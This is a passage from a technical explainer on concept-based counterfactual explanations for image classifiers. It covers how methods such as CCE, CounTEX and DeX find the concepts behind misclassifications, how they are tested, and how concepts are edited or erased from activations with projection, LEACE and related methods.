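| d_min | not needed | −0.6 |
| Margin of this image | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Allowed weights | 0 to 1.3 | −0.917 to 0 |

Stripes are absent, so CCE can only add them, and the upper limit is (1 + 0.3)/1 = 1.3. Dots are present, so CCE can only remove them, and the lower limit is (−0.6 − 0.5)/1.2 = −0.917. Dividing by d_min instead would give a lower limit of −1.1/−0.6 = +1.83.

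For weights s and t on stripes and dots, the logit gap becomes

−1.4 + 2s − 2.4t

Either adding 0.7 units of stripes or removing 0.583 units of dots raises it to zero. Both edits are within the limits and move the activation by the same amount, since 0.583 × 1.2 ≈ 0.7.

The penalties for adding stripes and removing dots differ because they apply to the weights. At the tie, the L1 penalty is 0.583α for removing dots and 0.7α for adding stripes. The L2 penalty is lower for a mixture. Adding 0.287 units of stripes and removing 0.344 units of dots also brings the gap to zero. Compared with removing dots alone, this lowers the square-root term to 0.448 but raises the sum of the absolute weights to 0.631. Among corrections that only reach the tie, removing dots alone has the lowest total penalty if α is at least five times β. If α is smaller, the best solution uses both concepts.

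The preference for dots comes entirely from d_max. If the most dotted example had a margin of 0.9 instead of 1.2, reaching the tie by removing dots would take 0.778 units, and the L1 penalty would favour adding stripes, even with the same image and classifier. A single unusual photograph among a concept's examples can therefore change which concept appears in the explanation.

CCE finds the weights by *projected gradient descent*. It computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and resets any weight that has left its allowed range to the nearest limit. With weights starting at zero, a step size of 0.1 and no penalties, the first step changes the weights to +0.16 for stripes and −0.19 for dots, which raises the gap to −0.62. CCE repeats these steps until the weights settle, even if the prediction becomes correct earlier,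 so the final weights depend on how strong the penalties are compared with the cross-entropy.

| Penalties and limits | Stripes | Dots | Zebra probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.01 | +1.03 | −0.92 | 95% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.01, no limits | 0 | −1.85 | 95% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | +0.32 | −0.51 | 62% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 0 | −0.65 | 54% |
| α = 2, β = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

With weak penalties and no limits, CCE would remove dots and leave stripes alone, but the margin for dots would fall to −1.72, almost three times as far below zero as in any observed image. With the limits, the weight for dots stops at −0.92, and CCE compensates by adding stripes, which get the largest weight. With α = 1, CCE again only removes dots, and with α = 2 the penalties are so strong that the prediction stays wrong.

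### How to read the weights

A positive weight means that adding the concept helps correct the prediction, and a negative weight means that removing it helps. Slides by Abid and colleagues show an example in which a classifier classifies a zebra as an African crocodile with 78% probability. CCE gives "field" a weight of 0.43 and "water" −0.79. The developer in the example concludes that the training data need zebras in more varied surroundings.

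The weight for water means that CCE moved the activation away from water by 79% of d_max, the largest margin observed for water, not that it removed 79% of the water. In the worked example, a weight of −0.417 brings the dots margin to zero, which puts the activation on the SVM's decision boundary. The weight of −0.583 that produces a tie takes the margin to −0.2, so the SVM classifies that activation as undotted.

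Several concepts in the bank also overlap, such as "bed", "bedclothes", "headboard" and "pillow", which tend to occur in the same pictures. If two concepts had identical directions and the same d_max, the L1 penalty would be the same however CCE divided the weight between them, and the L2 penalty would be lowest for an equal split. A total weight of 0.6 would then appear as 0.3 for each concept, and an unrelated concept with a weight of 0.4 would rank above both, so it's better to read the top few concepts together than to rely on the first one.

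### One concept at a time

An earlier version of the method, in Abid and Zou's *Meaningfully Explaining a Model's Mistakes* (2021), tested concepts one at a time instead of searching over them jointly. For each concept, it moved the activation a fixed distance along the concept's direction and recorded the change in the probability of the true class. The distance was always 10,000, in the activation units of a layer of SqueezeNet, a small image network. Abid and Zou reported that the results didn't depend much on this distance. The 2022 paper keeps this approach for comparison under the name *univariate CCE*, but replaces the fixed distance with d_max, so every concept gets a weight of 1.

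In the worked example, adding a full unit of stripes raises the zebra's probability from 20% to 65%, a score of +0.45. Adding a full unit of dots lowers it from 20% to 2%, a score of −0.18. Abid and Zou read a large negative score as a sign that removing the concept would help, and here it does. But the size of the score understates the benefit. Removing dots as far as the limit allows raises the probability to 69%, slightly above the 65% from adding stripes. Dots get a small score because univariate CCE only tests adding them, and a probability of 20% can't fall by more than 20 points.

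The univariate version doesn't check validity either, so it tests the effect of adding dots to a photograph that already has them. It also can't find a correction that needs two concepts together, or detect that two high-scoring concepts are really the same. But it has no penalties to set, and each score is easy to interpret. In tests where Abid and colleagues had planted the cause of the errors, it did almost as well on average as the full method.

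### CounTEX: concepts from text

CCE's results depend on which images define each concept, as Kim, Oh and colleagues showed in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023). For each concept, they drew two random sets from CCE's example images, each with 30 images that contain the concept and 30 that don't, and trained a direction on each set. The two directions for stripes had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and most of the 170 concepts showed similar disagreement. When they ran CCE with each set of directions, the two concept rankings for the same prediction had very little in common. CCE normally learns from about 100 images of each kind, so this test is harsher than normal use, but a user with a small collection of medical images could easily have this few.

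Their own method, CounTEX, derives directions from text instead. The direction for stripes is the vector for "A photo of striped object" minus the vector for "A photo of object", scaled to length 1. The wording depends on the type of concept, so the prompt for a material is "A photo of object made of …". Adding a concept to the bank only requires typing its name, and one of the banks they used has 1,197 concepts.

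CounTEX makes the edit in CLIP's space, using two small neural networks. P translates the classifier's activations into CLIP vectors, and Q translates CLIP vectors back into activations. The edited activation is

a′ = Q(P(a) + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ)

and the rest of the classifier then processes it as usual. Kim, Oh and colleagues trained both networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without using its labels. As with the linear map in the previous section, training matches the vectors that the two encoders produce for the same image. A final round of training also penalises the difference between Q(P(a)) and a, the error of a round trip with no edit.

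The translation still has some error. For ResNet18, the squared error of Q was 33% of the activation's squared length, and for ResNet50 it was 23%. Two images of the same class differed by 71% and 77% on the same measure, so the translated activation is much closer to the original than the activation of another image from the same class would be. Because Q(P(a)) isn't exactly a, the classifier receives a slightly different activation even when every weight is zero. The sparse autoencoders in the previous section avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit, but the formula for CounTEX has no such step. A classifier built directly on CLIP's image encoder needs no translation.

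CounTEX minimises

CE + α (Σᵢ |wᵢ| + √(Σᵢ wᵢ²)) + β × (mean squared change in the CLIP vector)

with α and β both set to 0.1. The last term keeps the whole edit small, whichever concepts it uses, and CCE has nothing like it. But CounTEX has no validity bounds, so it can add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent. It also stops as soon as the prediction changes to the target class, without waiting for the weights to settle.

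In the worked example, this would give yet another explanation. Without the scaling by d_max, a unit of stripes and a unit of dots affect the logit gap equally. If both weights start at zero, their magnitudes grow at the same rate, and the prediction changes when stripes reach about +0.35 and dots about −0.35. The penalties have little influence, and the starting weights and step size matter more, because the search ends before the penalties can balance the cross-entropy.

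The step size in the paper is 10⁻¹⁰, with a maximum of 100 steps. The weights would hardly move in 100 steps unless the gradients were enormous, so this may be another misprint. The code is not public, so Baia and Cavallaro (2025) wrote their own version for *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* and used a step size of 10⁻².

### The reported comparison with CCE

To compare the two methods, Kim, Oh and colleagues determined which concepts an explanation should contain from two datasets that list the attributes of each class. AwA2 has 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, and CUB has 200 kinds of bird and 312 attributes. An explanation that changes a prediction from "zebra" to "polar bear", for example, should give positive weights to attributes that only polar bears have and negative weights to those that only zebras have. Attributes that both classes have or both lack are left out of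 the score. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attribute of the target class gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen attribute of the original class.

| Classifier | Dataset | CCE | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear head | AwA2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| CLIP with a linear head | CUB | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | AwA2 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
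| ResNet18 | CUB | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50 | AwA2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | CUB | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX scores higher in all six cases. However, the directions for CCE came from images that Kim, Oh and colleagues collected with Google image search, so part of the difference may reflect the quality of those images. The test also measures whether an explanation agrees with a description of the animals, and a classifier may not use the attributes in that description. If a classifier recognised polar bears by an attribute that isn't on the list, an explanation that included it wouldn't score any higher for doing so. The images were selected at random, with various target classes, so the comparison isn't specifically about mistakes.

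The paper's stability test is also somewhat uneven. The ranking of concepts barely changed when Kim, Oh and colleagues reworded the text templates, for instance by replacing "containing" with "having". They contrast this with CCE's unstable rankings, but swapping a synonym is a much smaller change than drawing new example images.

One CounTEX example is more convincing because it was tested by editing the image, not just the activation. A classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and CounTEX gave "water" the largest positive weight and "field" the largest negative one. When an image generator changed the background to water and kept the animal, the classifier recognised the hippopotamus. In the training images, rhinoceroses mostly stood in fields and hippopotamuses were often in water. The edit added water and removed the field at the same time, so we can't tell which change made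 the difference.

### An independent test of CounTEX

Baia and Cavallaro applied their version of CounTEX to classifiers that label photographs as private or public. It changed the prediction for every private image in both datasets, but often by altering more than 50 concepts. They also used an automatic tagger to check whether the concepts in each explanation were in the picture. Of the three most important concepts for each image, only 35% were in the picture for one dataset and 15% for the other. Many images got identical or nearly identical explanations.

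The concept list may explain some of this, since they adapted it from an existing list of privacy topics and it may not have suited the pictures. But one would also expect this result from CounTEX because it has no validity bounds to stop it from removing something that isn't there. On one dataset, CounTEX also changed far fewer predictions when Baia and Cavallaro required the new prediction to be confident, which is consistent with a search that ends as soon as the class changes.

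Their alternative, DeX, uses one model to describe the image and another to extract tags from the description, such as "woman" or "romantic moment". It then subtracts the text direction for up to three tags at a time to see if the prediction changes. This changed the prediction for 99% of the private images in one dataset and 92% in the other, and the tagger found 75 to 77% of the concepts in the pictures. The second result is partly due to DeX only considering concepts from a description of the image. For the same reason, DeX can't attribute a mistake to a missing concept, such as stripes on a zebra.

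Other methods let a person choose the concepts. In a second edit to the driveway scene from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, replacing the building with an airplane changed the prediction to "runway" with 57% confidence. The method of Oueslati and colleagues lets users switch concepts on or off, and a generative model redraws the relevant parts of the picture to show each change. Both test changes that the user already has in mind, whereas CCE and CounTEX search a whole concept bank and can find concepts that nobody suspected.

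A search that large might find an edit that changes the prediction by luck. Baia and Cavallaro checked this by adding random noise to the image vectors, up to 200 times per image. The noise changed the prediction at least once for 22% of the private images in one dataset and 46% in the other. When they required at least 70% confidence in the new prediction, these figures fell to 3% and 26%, while removing concepts with DeX still worked for most images.

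## Do the weights name the cause of a mistake?

When CCE corrects a misclassified zebra by adding stripes, a developer may conclude that the network failed because the stripes were faint. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The edited activation gets the correct class.
2. The edit is small, and each concept stays within the range seen in real images.
3. Therefore, the concepts in the edit explain the mistake.

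Anyone can check the first step by running the head on the edited activation, and CCE's penalties and validity bounds are meant to ensure the second. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a correction can compensate for a fault elsewhere, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Showing that faint stripes caused the error requires showing that the network would have recognised this zebra with normal stripes. A successful edit suggests this only if adding the stripes direction has the same effect as real stripes, and it is weak evidence if many unrelated edits work equally well.

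### Planted correlations

Usually nobody knows why a network got a particular photograph wrong, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Abid and colleagues therefore built a known cause of mistakes into the training data. They took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, using 750 photographs, to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set, one animal always appeared with some other thing. If all the dogs were in snow, for example, the network should fail on dogs without snow.

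Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks with different pairings. For each one, they ran CCE on 50 misclassified pictures of the affected animal that lacked the planted concept, and measured how often that concept was among the top three in the explanation. This fraction, called *precision at 3*, averaged 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the univariate version and 0.02 for concepts picked at random. CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method that also uses concepts but has no validity bounds, reached 0.73. That figure may understate CoCoX's performance, because its public code omits the algorithm and its paper omits the settings, so Abid and colleagues had to write their own version.

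The full method's advantage over the univariate version comes almost entirely from one scenario, dogs with chairs, where it scored 0.98 and the univariate version scored 0.36. In the other 19 scenarios, both averaged 0.94.

Abid and colleagues also ran CCE on a control network, which they had trained on the same animals in mixed surroundings. On the same test pictures, the planted concept reached the top three only 4% of the time. The control network probably classified many of these pictures correctly, which would leave CCE little to correct, so the contrast is somewhat flattering. The table shows some of the scenarios. (The appendix figures for the control network average 7%, not the 4% in the main text.)

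| Animal and planted concept | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it | In CCE's top three | In the top three, control network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 76% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Cat, computer | 100% | 68% | 98% | 0% |
| Dog, grass | 96% | 56% | 70% | 0% |
| Bird, water | 78% | 42% | 96% | 66% |
| Dog, horse | 70% | 36% | 100% | 50% |
| Elephant, building | 82% | 72% | 100% | 0% |
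| Average of all 20 | 82% | 50% | 95% | 7% |

CCE is good at finding what a network has learned to associate with a class. It found the planted concept in most scenarios, even when only about 20% of the animal's training pictures contained it.

The planted concept may not have caused every mistake. The elephant network misclassified 28% of elephants without a building, but it also misclassified 18% of elephants with one. If errors unrelated to a missing building are equally common in both groups, they make up almost two thirds of the mistakes on elephants without a building, and adding a building would not have prevented them. CCE still put "building" in the top three every time. Across all 20 scenarios, the same calculation suggests that a little over a third of the mistakes had some other cause. Each accuracy comes from only 50 pictures, so these estimates are rough, but they are far from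 95%.

The linear head explains why this happens. Let hₖ be the list of weights that the head uses for class k. Giving concept i a weight of wᵢ changes the logit gap by

wᵢ d_max,ᵢ (h_true − h_wrong) · vᵢ

The activation doesn't appear in this formula. If the network misclassifies two dogs as cats, adding a unit of snow changes the gap by the same amount for both, whatever caused each mistake. The photograph affects the result only through the validity bounds, the size of the gap and the scores of the other classes. Once a network has learned to associate dogs with snow, adding snow will help correct almost any misclassified photograph of a dog without snow. CCE's result is therefore better evidence of a bias in the network than of the cause of a single error.

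### Apples, skin and X-rays

The grayed-apple experiment comes closer to testing the cause of an individual error, because it changes the image itself. SqueezeNet's training pictures of Granny Smith apples, a green variety, were all in colour. Abid and colleagues took a photograph that the network classified correctly and blended it step by step with a grayscale copy. As the colour faded, the probability of "Granny Smith" fell and CCE's score for "greenness" rose. They repeated this with 25 photographs. Only the colour changed, so we know what caused the errors. But graying a picture removes every colour, so the test can't separate greenness from colour in general. We also can't tell from a rising score whether greenness ranked above other concepts.

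Abid and colleagues also knew the planted associations in the water-and-bed test of the validity bounds, which used 50 training pictures of each kind. But that test showed only that the bounds remove impossible explanations on a few example pictures, not that the remaining explanations are correct.

The medical results have less ground truth to check them against. Abid and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 114 skin conditions, and it was right 20% of the time. Its training images of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate types and only 24 of the darkest. The researchers examined 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative weights.

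The training data is imbalanced, but it is only inferred that the imbalance caused these errors. A network that is wrong four times out of five also makes many mistakes on light skin. The validity bounds allow CCE to remove dark skin only where the SVM detects it, so "remove dark skin" should hardly ever appear in explanations of errors on light skin, even if they have the same cause as errors on dark skin. Comparing error rates for the same condition on light and dark skin would be a more direct test.

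CCE attributed mistakes on other skin images to blur, too little zoom or too much hair. A dermatologist judged these to be plausible reasons why the images were difficult. CCE also sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think these directions happen to resemble skin textures for which the bank has no concept, and say that a user can easily discard them. But if users keep only the concepts that sound right, the explanations will seem sensible whether or not they are correct.

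In the chest X-ray test, a network had learned to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from images taken from the front or back. Abid and colleagues applied it to images from another hospital, which included side views, and picked 150 side views that it had misclassified. The concept "lateral view" got the most negative weight in all 150. A cardiologist agreed that a network which had never seen a side view might fail on one. These images were certainly side views, and the training data had none, but the network also makes mistakes on frontal images, so some of the 150 errors might have occurred from any angle. The test also used few clinical concepts (two views, two other diseases, gender and being under 24), so coming first is less impressive than it would be among 168.

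### Rival corrections and missing concepts

One objection to the inference is that too many edits can correct a prediction. With a linear head, any direction that isn't exactly neutral between the two classes will close the gap if the step is long enough. Requiring a small edit rules out most of these directions. In the 512 dimensions of ResNet18's last activation, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 (1/√512) with the direction that closes the gap fastest, so it needs a step about 23 times as long. But a concept bank contains many concepts associated with the true class, and several of them may close the gap with a modest step. The control network provides a better reply to the objection. It had the same encoder and saw the same test pictures, so if CCE had picked the planted concepts merely because they easily corrected predictions, they should have appeared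 there too. For most pairings they didn't, but "water" appeared for 66% of the birds and "horse" for half of the dogs. The control network may have learned these associations from ordinary photographs, or the directions may just be effective at correcting predictions for those animals. We can't tell which from CCE's output.

The smallest correction may also not be the best explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit misclassified drawings so that the program would get them right. Forty-two people worked on handwritten digits, and five tried a pilot version with doodles of objects. For each picture they were told both labels, for example that the program had taken a 5 for a 3, and then added or erased pixels. One group working on digits was explicitly told to make the smallest possible changes. People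 made meaningful, larger-than-minimal changes that brought the drawing closer to a typical example of the correct class. These edits show what people regard as a helpful explanation, but the participants did not know what the network was doing. A small edit may still be closer to the cause of the mistake, though it is not necessarily the explanation a person would give.

The bank may also lack the true cause. Abid and colleagues tested this by deleting the planted concept from the bank and repeating all 20 scenarios. They describe the concepts that then rank highest as hints at the missing one. That description fits dogs with beds, where the top five were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. But without "snow" in the bank, the top five for dogs were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, and for elephants with buildings they were horse, cow, pedestal, car and bucket. "Mountain"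 could be read as a hint at snow, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have as much reason to collect photographs of dogs with cars.

If the bank lacks the true cause, the user can't tell from the output, because some combination of other concepts will usually correct the prediction anyway. A bank of 168 directions can cover at most 168 of the activation's 512 dimensions, and it has no concept for a cause that lies in the rest. Abid and colleagues recommend consulting experts when building a bank and suggest learning concepts automatically. A larger bank is more likely to contain the true cause, but it also contains more of the other concepts that could correct the prediction.

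When concepts occur together, the weight is split among them, partly because their directions are entangled. Abid and colleagues looked at the top three concepts because the top one or two were less reliable. For dogs with cars, the first two were sometimes "bus" and "truck", which are at least related to traffic. For dogs with snow, they were sometimes "muzzle" and "dog". Adding "dog" would make a network more likely to answer "dog" in any case, so a high weight on that concept does not indicate whether snow caused the mistake.

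With the default settings, CCE can add "dog" only if the concept's SVM classifies the activation as not containing a dog. If "dog" gets a large positive weight for a photograph of a dog, either the SVM is mistaken or the activation doesn't represent the dog properly. In the second case, the fault lies in the encoder, and retraining the head on more varied backgrounds may not fix it.

### Encoder errors and head errors

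Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, distinguish these two kinds of fault. In an *encoder error*, the activation misrepresents the image. In a *head error*, the activation is adequate but the head draws the wrong conclusion from it. To tell them apart, they use CLIP as a second opinion. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing its image vector with the text vectors for captions such as "An image of a truck" and choosing the closest. The test for a misclassified image works as follows:

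1. Classify the image with CLIP alone. If CLIP gets it wrong, leave the image out.
2. Take the classifier's own activation and translate it into CLIP's space with a linear map of the kind that Moayeri and colleagues introduced.
3. Let CLIP classify the translated activation. If the answer is now wrong, count an encoder error. If it is still right, count a head error.

Both faults can affect the same image. Hu and colleagues count these cases as encoder errors, because fixing the encoder would also mean updating the head.

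They tried this on a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs, with 97% accuracy. It misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and the test attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. For one photograph of a ship, the translated activation was classified as a frog, so the encoder was at fault. For another, it was classified as a ship although the network had labeled the photograph a dog, so the head was at fault.

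Hu and colleagues checked the method by randomising some of the network's weights. When they randomised weights throughout the encoder, the test attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder, and when they randomised weights in the head, it attributed 98% to the head. It did much worse when they randomised only one block of layers within the encoder, attributing just 1,183 of the resulting errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the head. One possible reason is that this change shifted the activations enough to make the head misclassify them but left enough information for CLIP to recognise the object. The split of 61 to 84 is therefore quite uncertain. It also comes from one network and one dataset, and depends on both CLIP and the linear map. CLIP is unreliable in some conditions; its accuracy fell to 14.8% when Hu and colleagues changed the brightness of the images.

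Even so, the distinction matters for reading the weights. Suppose that CCE corrects a misclassified zebra by adding stripes. The stripes may be faint in the photograph. The encoder may have missed stripes that a person can see clearly. Or the activation may contain a low level of stripes that should have been enough, but the head gives too much weight to something else, which the extra stripes outweigh. CCE gives the same explanation in all three cases because it uses only the activation, not the picture. The remedies are, respectively, better photographs, a better encoder, and a retrained head. Looking at the picture helps to separate the first case from the others.

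The planted-bias experiment provides little evidence about encoder errors. Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so every fault they planted was in the head. Real networks can have faults in both the encoder and the head.

### Turning edited activations back into images

Perhaps no photograph would produce CCE's edited activation. One way to address this is to generate an image from that activation and test whether the full classifier, including its encoder, classifies the image correctly. This requires a decoder, a network that turns activations back into images.

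Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried this with chest X-rays. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They learned a concept vector in the space of these codes from 250 images with a disease and 250 without it. They then added the vector to an X-ray's code, or subtracted it, and decoded the result. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the heart in the decoded image grew or shrank as it should.

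The score measures whether the change occurred in the right place. It is the overlap between the altered area and a box marking the disease on the original X-ray, divided by their combined area, so 1 means a perfect match. The baseline was Latent Shift, which changes the code along the gradient of a disease classifier. The table gives the best result for any of the concept vectors.

| Finding | Latent Shift | Best concept vector |
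|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The concept vectors did better only for the enlarged heart, and only with an average of several vectors learned from one of the two datasets. Maksudov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. The autoencoder loses small details, so small abnormalities may disappear before anyone edits the code. A nodule can also be anywhere in the lung, and a single vector can't specify its location, whereas the heart is always in roughly the same place. The vectors were also unstable. Pairs of atelectasis vectors learned from different samples of the same dataset had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27.

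Their method also leaves out the classifier. The concept vectors come from disease labels and lie in the autoencoder's own internal space, so the decoded images show what a direction represents in the autoencoder but not why another network made a wrong diagnosis.

More recent work decodes the classifier's own space, or one that researchers can link to it. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data that others build on, such as CLIP. Bender and Morik leave this model unchanged and train a diffusion model to reconstruct images from its vectors. The diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise. A second code stores what the vector doesn't capture, such as background and texture. Changing the vector while keeping this code should produce the same picture with one property altered.

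A decoded picture can still fool the classifier the way an adversarial example does. To detect this, Bender and Morik train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and count a correction only if both classifiers change their answer to the target class. They assume that a trick exploiting one network's weights won't work on the other. On a blond-hair recognition task with a classifier built on CLIP, 49% of their pictures passed, compared with at most 11.5% for three earlier methods. With a ResNet18 on the same task, 42% passed. SCE, the method from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, reached 92% but is hundreds of times slower.

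A later, longer version of the work, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this test. SCE again has the higher rate, 96.5% to 58.9%, but random samples show that it often painted masks and textures on the faces, and these fooled both classifiers. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a person would see a meaningful change in the picture.

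The later paper also measures how many corrections survive decoding. Bender and colleagues use a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions in CLIP's space. For each direction, they move an image's vector to the highest or lowest value seen in real data, much as CCE's bounds do, and count three things:

- *latent flips*, where a linear approximation of the classifier changes its answer for the edited vector
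- *ambient flips*, where the real classifier changes its answer for the decoded picture
- *verified flips*, which are ambient flips where encoding the new picture again confirms that the intended direction moved the right way

They tested this on a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, whose training pictures they had selected so that it would rely on the jets of water that fireboats spray. The direction for water jets produced 444 latent flips, of which 109 remained after decoding and 92 passed the final check. A direction with the automatically generated name "hertfordshire" produced 309 latent flips, the second-highest number, but only 4 passed the final check. Judged by latent flips alone, it would have looked like one of the main causes of the classifier's decisions.

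A flip can be lost even when the direction is right. The approximation may not match the real classifier, which uses a different foundation model, or the decoder may have rendered the edit badly. Far fewer flips survived on these ordinary photographs than on faces or simple synthetic images. CCE avoids the approximation error by applying its edit to the classifier's own activation, but it does not test the edit on an image.

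The decoded pictures also show when a direction's name is misleading. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, one important direction was named "tracks". The pictures showed that it represented a view straight down a receding railway line, often with no car left in the scene, and the classifier labeled the empty track a freight car. Another direction, named "bin", changed the body of the car. A list of weights would have shown only these names, not what the directions changed. The pictures also show a limit of the verification, which confirms that the intended direction moved but not that the rest of the scene stayed the same.

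Further training gave more evidence that the water jet was a cause of the boat mistakes. Bender and colleagues marked three directions as irrelevant to the type of boat: the water jet, a firework-like spray and "hertfordshire". They then trained the classifier further on decoded pictures in which these had changed but the label had not. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. Most of the improvement was therefore on pictures where relying on the jet would have caused mistakes. The training targeted all three directions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

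## What it means to remove a concept

Removing a concept can mean several edits. CCE chooses how much of the concept to subtract by minimising its loss within set limits, while Bender and colleagues moved the value along a direction to the lowest found in real data. Other methods set the measured amount to zero or to an average, or try to make the concept undetectable. These edits can give different predictions for the same image, so a report that "removing spots changed the prediction" needs to include the formula for the edit.

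### Subtraction, projection and replacement

Let u be a concept direction of length 1 and a the activation. *Subtraction* removes a chosen amount δ:

a′ = a − δu

*Projection* removes everything that lies along the direction:

a′ = a − (u · a)u

*Replacement* sets the projection on u to a reference value r, such as the average for images without the concept:

a′ = a − (u · a − r)u

In the first section, the zebra's activation was (1, 3), the spots direction was (−0.6, 0.8) and the logit gap was 2a₁ − a₂. The activation's projection on the spots direction is 1.8. Suppose that the average projection for photographs of unspotted animals is 1.2.

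| Edit | Activation | Projection on spots | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 1.8 | −1 |
| Subtract 1 unit | (1.6, 2.2) | 0.8 | +1 |
| Project out | (2.08, 1.56) | 0 | +2.6 |
| Replace with 1.2 | (1.36, 2.52) | 1.2 | +0.2 |

All three edits correct the prediction, but by very different margins. Projecting out has the largest effect because it lowers the projection on spots to zero, far below the 1.2 of a typical unspotted photograph. Zero is only the origin of the coordinate system, and there may be no real image with that value. Replacement avoids this problem, but its result depends on the reference. If r = 1.5, which might be the average over all photographs, the gap is −0.4 and the model still classifies the zebra as a dog. Subtraction removes the same amount however much of the concept the image has, so repeating it removes more each time, whereas repeating a projection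 or a replacement has no further effect.

### Making a concept linearly undetectable

A projection sets one particular measurement of the concept to zero, but another linear classifier may still detect the concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) prevents this for a whole set of activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if activations with and without the concept have the same average. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every activation with its group's average can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. If the two averages are equal, all the replaced activations are identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

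Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance:

a′ = a − W⁺PW(a − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a single yes-or-no concept the formula reduces to

a′ = a − [k · (a − μ) / (k · d)] d, with k = Σ⁻¹d

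where d is the pattern-based CAV (the difference between the two averages) and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The vector k is the normal of a least-squares classifier, so LEACE measures the concept with one vector and moves the activation along the other.

In the brightness example from the second section, d is (1, 0) and k is proportional to (1, −0.8). Suppose half the images are striped. If we projected out the classifier normal (1, −0.8), the two averages would still differ, and a new linear classifier could still classify 62% of images correctly. Projecting out (1, 0) around the average makes stripes linearly undetectable, but it also discards all the brightness information in the first entry and produces an average squared change of 0.875. LEACE also makes stripes linearly undetectable, with an average squared change of 0.475. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain projection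 is a special case of LEACE for activations that have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. If striped images had projections of −2 and +2 equally often and unstriped images had 0, the averages would be equal, but a rule based on the size of the projection would separate them perfectly. A head with nonlinear layers could therefore still respond to a concept after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erased representations with nonlinear classifiers for this reason. It also points out that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking images when the averages are equal. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear detector without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

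Belrose and colleagues showed why the size of an edit matters by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measuring how badly it then predicted text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method, SAL, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Erasing random directions instead left the error at 0.69. They conclude that SAL damages other useful features, so an experiment using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. An image classifier's prediction may also change because the edit damaged other features. Erasing an equal number of random directions is a quick check for this, although it can't detect damage to features that correlate with the concept.

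### Erasing one concept among hundreds

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, compares three ways of erasing a concept from an image classifier's activations, all applied in CLIP's space. The *strength* of a concept is the cosine similarity between the translated activation z and the concept's text vector c, after subtracting the average image vector from z and the average text vector from c. Ideally, erasing a concept sets its strength to zero and leaves the strengths of all other concepts in the vocabulary unchanged.

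The new method in the paper, *Ortho*, comes close to this. It looks for the vector r nearest to z that has a dot product of zero with every erased concept and the same dot product as before with every other one. If the columns of the matrix C are the concept vectors and t lists the required dot products, the solution is

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC

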